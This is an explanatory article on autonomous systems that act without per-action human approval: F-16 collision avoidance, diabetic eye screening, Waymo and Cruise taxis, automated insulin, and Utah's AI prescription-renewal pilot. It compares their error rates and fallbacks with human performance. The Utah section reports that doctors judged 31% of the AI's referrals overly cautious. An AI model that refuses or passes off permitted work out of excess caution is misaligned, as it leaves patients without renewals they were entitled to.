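Companies seldom publish how often their AI agents are wrong. But several narrower systems have done dangerous work for years without a person approving each action, and researchers have compared some of them with people. They range from a system that performs a single emergency manoeuvre in a fighter jet to taxis that drive themselves through a city. In Utah's prescription pilot, by contrast, the state is still deciding whether to let the system act alone.

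### One manoeuvre in an F-16

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system can only roll the wings level and pull up, and then it returns control to the pilot. It stays off in some situations, such as landing, and the pilot can override it. It could do harm by pulling up when it shouldn't, for instance into another aircraft. If it fails to pull up, the pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it, unless the pilot was relying on it.

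The US Air Force and NASA spent years flight-testing the system, with pilots diving at real mountains, before the Air Force began fitting it to its F-16s in late 2014. Until then, by the Air Force's figures, flying a working aircraft into the ground had accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. By mid-2019, Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots.

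These counts come from the manufacturer and the operator, but the individual saves are fairly convincing. When the flight recorder shows an aircraft diving at the ground with its pilot unconscious, it would almost certainly have crashed without the system. The rate is less certain. If saves occur at random, seven of them are compatible with an expected number from about three to 14. A count of saves also leaves out unnecessary pull-ups and any accidents they caused.

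### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images. Its worst error is to miss serious disease in someone who then goes untreated. The damage usually develops slowly, so a screening the following year may detect the missed disease, though some patients won't come back.

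The program can output an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, to screen again in 12 months, or to take better photographs. The original authorisation covered adults aged 22 and over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss were supposed to see a specialist instead. Staff also refer patients to a specialist when they can't get a usable photograph.

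*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the trial behind the authorisation. The researchers recruited 900 people at ten primary-care sites and had an independent reading centre grade more detailed images of the same eyes. The program detected 87.2% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The targets, set beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be below the target. The trial was paid for by the company, which Abràmoff had founded.

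Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. At the trial's rates, the program would correctly refer 87 of them, miss 13, and also refer 84 healthy people. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected a smaller share of cases, between 33% and 73%, when judged against the same kind of detailed images.

Later studies in ordinary clinics gave mixed results. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven screening algorithms on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The algorithms' detection rates ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than the veterans' health service's existing human graders. The researchers didn't reveal which company made each algorithm, so clinics couldn't use the results to avoid the worst one.

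*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede et al., 2020) followed Google's system in 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 21% of the images that nurses took in the first six months, often because the rooms were too bright. Rejecting a poor image is cautious, but the patient then had to see a specialist, which could mean missing a day's work even if nothing was wrong. In a 2022 study of about 7,600 Thai patients, which Google's researchers helped run, the system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases and specialists caught 85%, with nearly identical false-alarm rates.

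The largest benefit may be that more patients get examined. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those referred. Even a doctor who never missed a case could find disease only in the 22% who attended. Abràmoff was also one of the researchers on this trial, but whether a patient completed an examination is hard to misjudge.

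### Driverless taxis, and one that stopped

A driverless taxi can kill its passengers or people nearby at any moment while it is driving. Waymo, the largest US operator, lets its software steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver in the car. Remote staff can help the software interpret a confusing scene, but Waymo says they don't drive the car. The company only allows its cars to drive in places it has mapped and conditions it has approved, and for years it didn't take paying passengers on freeways. If the software can't continue, the car is supposed to pull over or stop.

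California makes self-driving car companies test first with a safety driver and then without one, and then apply for separate permits to deploy the cars and to charge for rides. It doesn't require a demonstrated crash rate. Most of the statistical evidence has therefore come from driving with the public on the road.

Waymo's own researchers made the main comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025. It estimates that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads in the same cities (95% interval 39% to 99%). Waymo's update at 96 million miles, up to June 2025, put the reduction at 91%.

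The insurer Swiss Re supplied a different baseline for a study it wrote with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, people made two injury claims for which Waymo was liable, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. Claims are a useful measure because Waymo doesn't decide when somebody files one. But the figure isn't fully independent, since Waymo co-wrote the study, and a few of the claims were still open.

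Even the lower end of Kusano's interval would be a large improvement, but this evidence doesn't establish Waymo's death rate. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about one death in the 96 million miles. That is too few events to detect whether Waymo's death rate is a few times higher or lower. The usual human baseline also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, but perhaps the wrong one for a sober passenger deciding whether to take one.

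Averages can also hide a systematic fault. By December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus. Some happened after an update meant to fix the problem, and Waymo recalled the software. The same month, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. So many cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff at once that responses were slow, and cars stood still in the road. Stopping is a poor fallback when a whole fleet does it at once, even though it is reasonable for one car.

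Cruise, Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost its permits after one of its taxis injured a pedestrian while carrying out a fallback response. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her in front of the taxi, which braked but struck her. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi carried out its programmed fallback of pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. Staying where it was would have been much safer, but the software had not detected that she was under the car.

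California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's motor-vehicle department said that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had not at first shown it the part of the video with the dragging. Cruise disputed the claim about the video. It stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. General Motors, its owner, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The crash showed that Cruise's engineers hadn't made the fallback safe in a state that a collision could easily produce, though one crash is little evidence of the company's overall crash rate. The regulator could also no longer rely on Cruise to report such incidents.

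### Insulin, adjusted every few minutes

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the pump's output without asking the patient to approve each change. The worst error is a large overdose, but a failure to deliver insulin can also be fatal, though more slowly. Control-IQ, a widely used system, can raise, lower or suspend the background flow and give limited correction doses at most once an hour. The patient still enters meals. Control-IQ's first authorisation covered people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes, except those who used the least insulin. If the sensor signal disappears, the pump returns to a background rate set by the patient and doctor.

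Control-IQ has better trial evidence than the other systems. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to use either Control-IQ or an ordinary pump and sensor for six months. The share of time that blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about two and a half hours a day. The University of Virginia, where the algorithm originated, led the trial, but public money paid for it and a separate research centre coordinated the data.

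The trial has an unusually good human baseline because people in the comparison group had the same condition, used a similar sensor and made the adjustments themselves. Neither group had a severe low. The automated group had 112 people using the system for half a year, or 56 patient-years, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be up to about five severe lows per 100 patient-years. The trial was good evidence of better everyday control but weak evidence about severe lows, which can kill. One person in the automated group had ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a fault in the tubing that carries insulin into the body.

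Breton and Kovatchev (2021), who helped develop the algorithm, then examined a year of data from 9,451 users. Time in range rose from 64% to 74%, almost exactly the gain in the trial. The study had no control group, and people who stop using a pump drop out of its data, but the agreement with the trial is encouraging.

Harm also came from faults outside the dosing algorithm. In 2024, the manufacturer, Tandem, corrected a version of its iPhone app that could crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart made the app contact the pump, which drained the pump's battery until it shut down early. The company had received 224 reports of injury and none of death. A limit on doses could not have prevented this, because the pump stopped delivering insulin.

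### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI that renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start a drug or change a dose.

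The original list had 192 entries in nine groups. It includes vitamin E and melatonin, but also apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent clots and can cause severe bleeding. If the AI renews either drug for a patient who has begun to bleed internally, the patient could die. Refusing a renewal could be as bad, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke. The harm from an error varies greatly within the single action "renew".

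The AI system renewing prescriptions in Utah may not renew controlled substances. It also may not renew injectables, ADHD drugs or pain drugs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The exclusion of pain drugs can't be complete, though, because the list of drugs the system may renew includes ibuprofen and ketorolac. Patients must also see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

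Patients prove their identity and photograph the bottle or label. The AI compares these details with prescription records from the Surescripts network and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. It relies on the patient's answers for much of this information. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal a condition the patient forgot to mention.

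If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the AI must pass it to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. But if the AI can't read the label or match the name, the agreement only requires it to give the patient an e-mail address for technical support. That is a poor fallback for a patient who is about to run out of tablets and doesn't think to ask for a doctor.

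Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care cases, with the company's founders among its co-authors. Doctronic says the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of the cases, but the top diagnosis agreed in only 81%. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from noticing that a long-standing drug has become unsafe.

The state therefore planned to collect evidence in phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review each one afterwards, and in the third they check a monthly sample of 5 to 10%. The agreement originally let the AI leave the first phase after 250 patients. It listed measures such as how often the AI and doctors agreed, but set no pass mark for them.

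Utah later narrowed these terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each drug group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must still approve the move. Easy renewals for vitamins therefore no longer count as evidence about blood thinners. Even if all 250 renewals in a group were correct, its true error rate could still be about 1.2%. The state also removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them, and butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches.

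Results from the first five months came out in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In total, at least one doctor considered 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.

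Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first doctor questioned about 65 of these, and neither doctor was satisfied with about 22. A doctor's request for a laboratory result doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. But the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A fair check would also give the second doctor a random sample of the cases the first had approved.

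The AI sent the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, who thought 31% of those referrals were overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the state's office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If it does, the earlier reviews will be less informative about the borderline cases that the system newly approves.

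Doctronic's own doctors made all these judgments, on a small sample, though the state has begun an independent review. Their agreement with the AI also doesn't show how well doctors would do the same task. To measure that, the state would need some doctors to handle similar requests in the ordinary way, and others to judge their decisions and the AI's without knowing which were which. The AI might do better in that comparison, because busy doctors often renew prescriptions without talking to the patient.

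About three months after launch, the office's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between the AI and the doctors on a published scale of medical risk, and reported none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the safety record up to that point reflects the combined work of the AI and the doctors.

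The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement for the Doctronic pilot only after it was made, and in April it asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), mainly because a doctor was reviewing every decision. That is a fair answer for the first phase if the doctors review carefully, but it doesn't address the objection to later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argued that renewal often needs individual judgment and isn't low-risk paperwork. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence supports them.

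The plan for the second phase is unclear. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10%. If one renewal in 200 were harmful, a full review of 1,000 renewals would include about five harmful ones, while a 10% sample would most likely include none.

Accountability is also less clear than the state suggests. The state says that each renewal carries a licensed physician's name and that the licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But under the agreement, the licensing division will not enforce several conduct rules against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. Injured patients can still sue. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's own accountability,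 although Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that she considers the safeguards meaningful.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Its term ran to October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision. On 5 October, the state announced three more pilots, for prescription renewals, acne and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Unlike Doctronic's system, the acne system may choose a first treatment, and the state's terms for such systems are stricter in several ways.

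| | Doctronic's renewals | New treatment pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Review at first | One doctor approves each renewal | Two doctors independently approve each prescription |
| Condition for less review | 250 prescriptions in the drug group, and the state's approval | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed exclusion, across hundreds of cases |
| Later sampling | 5 to 10% a month | At least 10% a month, plus every reported injury or disagreement |

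After a severe injury or a critical failure, a treatment pilot must also go back to full review by doctors, which gives the whole deployment a safe fallback. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic fallback, though the state can end that pilot at any time.

### Limits, technology or easy cases?

The developers chose easy cases to some extent, which may help explain the good results. The eye trial left out people with known eye disease, Utah's patients are supposed to be stable, and Waymo chose its cities. Choosing cases is a legitimate way to make a system safe, but it makes comparing the system with people unfair if people also have to handle the excluded cases.

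This objection has little force against the insulin trial, since both groups met the same entry conditions. It has some force against Waymo's results, because its researchers adjusted for location and type of road but couldn't adjust for everything. It is strongest against Utah's results, because the AI hands over the 28% of requests that are hard for it, and nobody has measured how well doctors do on the rest. In the F-16, the difficulty of a task depends on who is flying, since a computer with a map of the terrain can easily recover from a dive when an unconscious pilot can't.

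The quality of the technology also matters. The seven eye-screening algorithms did the same job on the same veterans' images, but one found 86% of the disease while another found 51%. If a short list of outputs were enough, they would have done about equally well. Limiting a screening program's outputs prevents it from prescribing the wrong drug, but doesn't help it detect a haemorrhage.

The limits on a system's actions explain more about what happens after an error. An eye disease that a system misses can still be found the next year, and a wrong insulin adjustment lasts only until the next reading unless the dose was large. But a driverless taxi's permitted actions include driving into someone at full speed, and no outside reviewer could stop it in time. Its safety therefore depends much more on good driving, which is why judging it takes so many millions of miles of evidence, and even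 those miles are still too few to judge its effect on deaths.

Several of the worst problems arose outside the main function, which developers had tested most. Cruise's car was moving out of the way, Tandem's app was only supposed to display data and send commands, and Waymo's cars were waiting for help. A deployer with good evidence about the main function should therefore test the fallback and the supporting software just as thoroughly, including cases where many copies need the fallback at once.

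We can't tell from these cases how often limiting a system's actions makes it safe enough, because most of them got through years of trials or a regulator's review, and developers rarely publicise the systems they abandoned earlier. A fair estimate would need a list of every task that developers tried to automate with a small action set, including the failures.

The more successful systems also had a quick and fairly objective signal of error, which most AI agents lack. A glucose sensor takes a reading every few minutes, a crash leaves a damaged car, and a reading centre can grade the same eye again. Utah's system gets a much weaker signal. If a renewed blood thinner causes a bleed three weeks later, the patient goes to a hospital, which may not know that an AI renewed the drug. The agreement requires Doctronic to report the injuries it learns of. The state could look for the others by comparing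 hospital admissions among Doctronic's patients with those among similar patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs.
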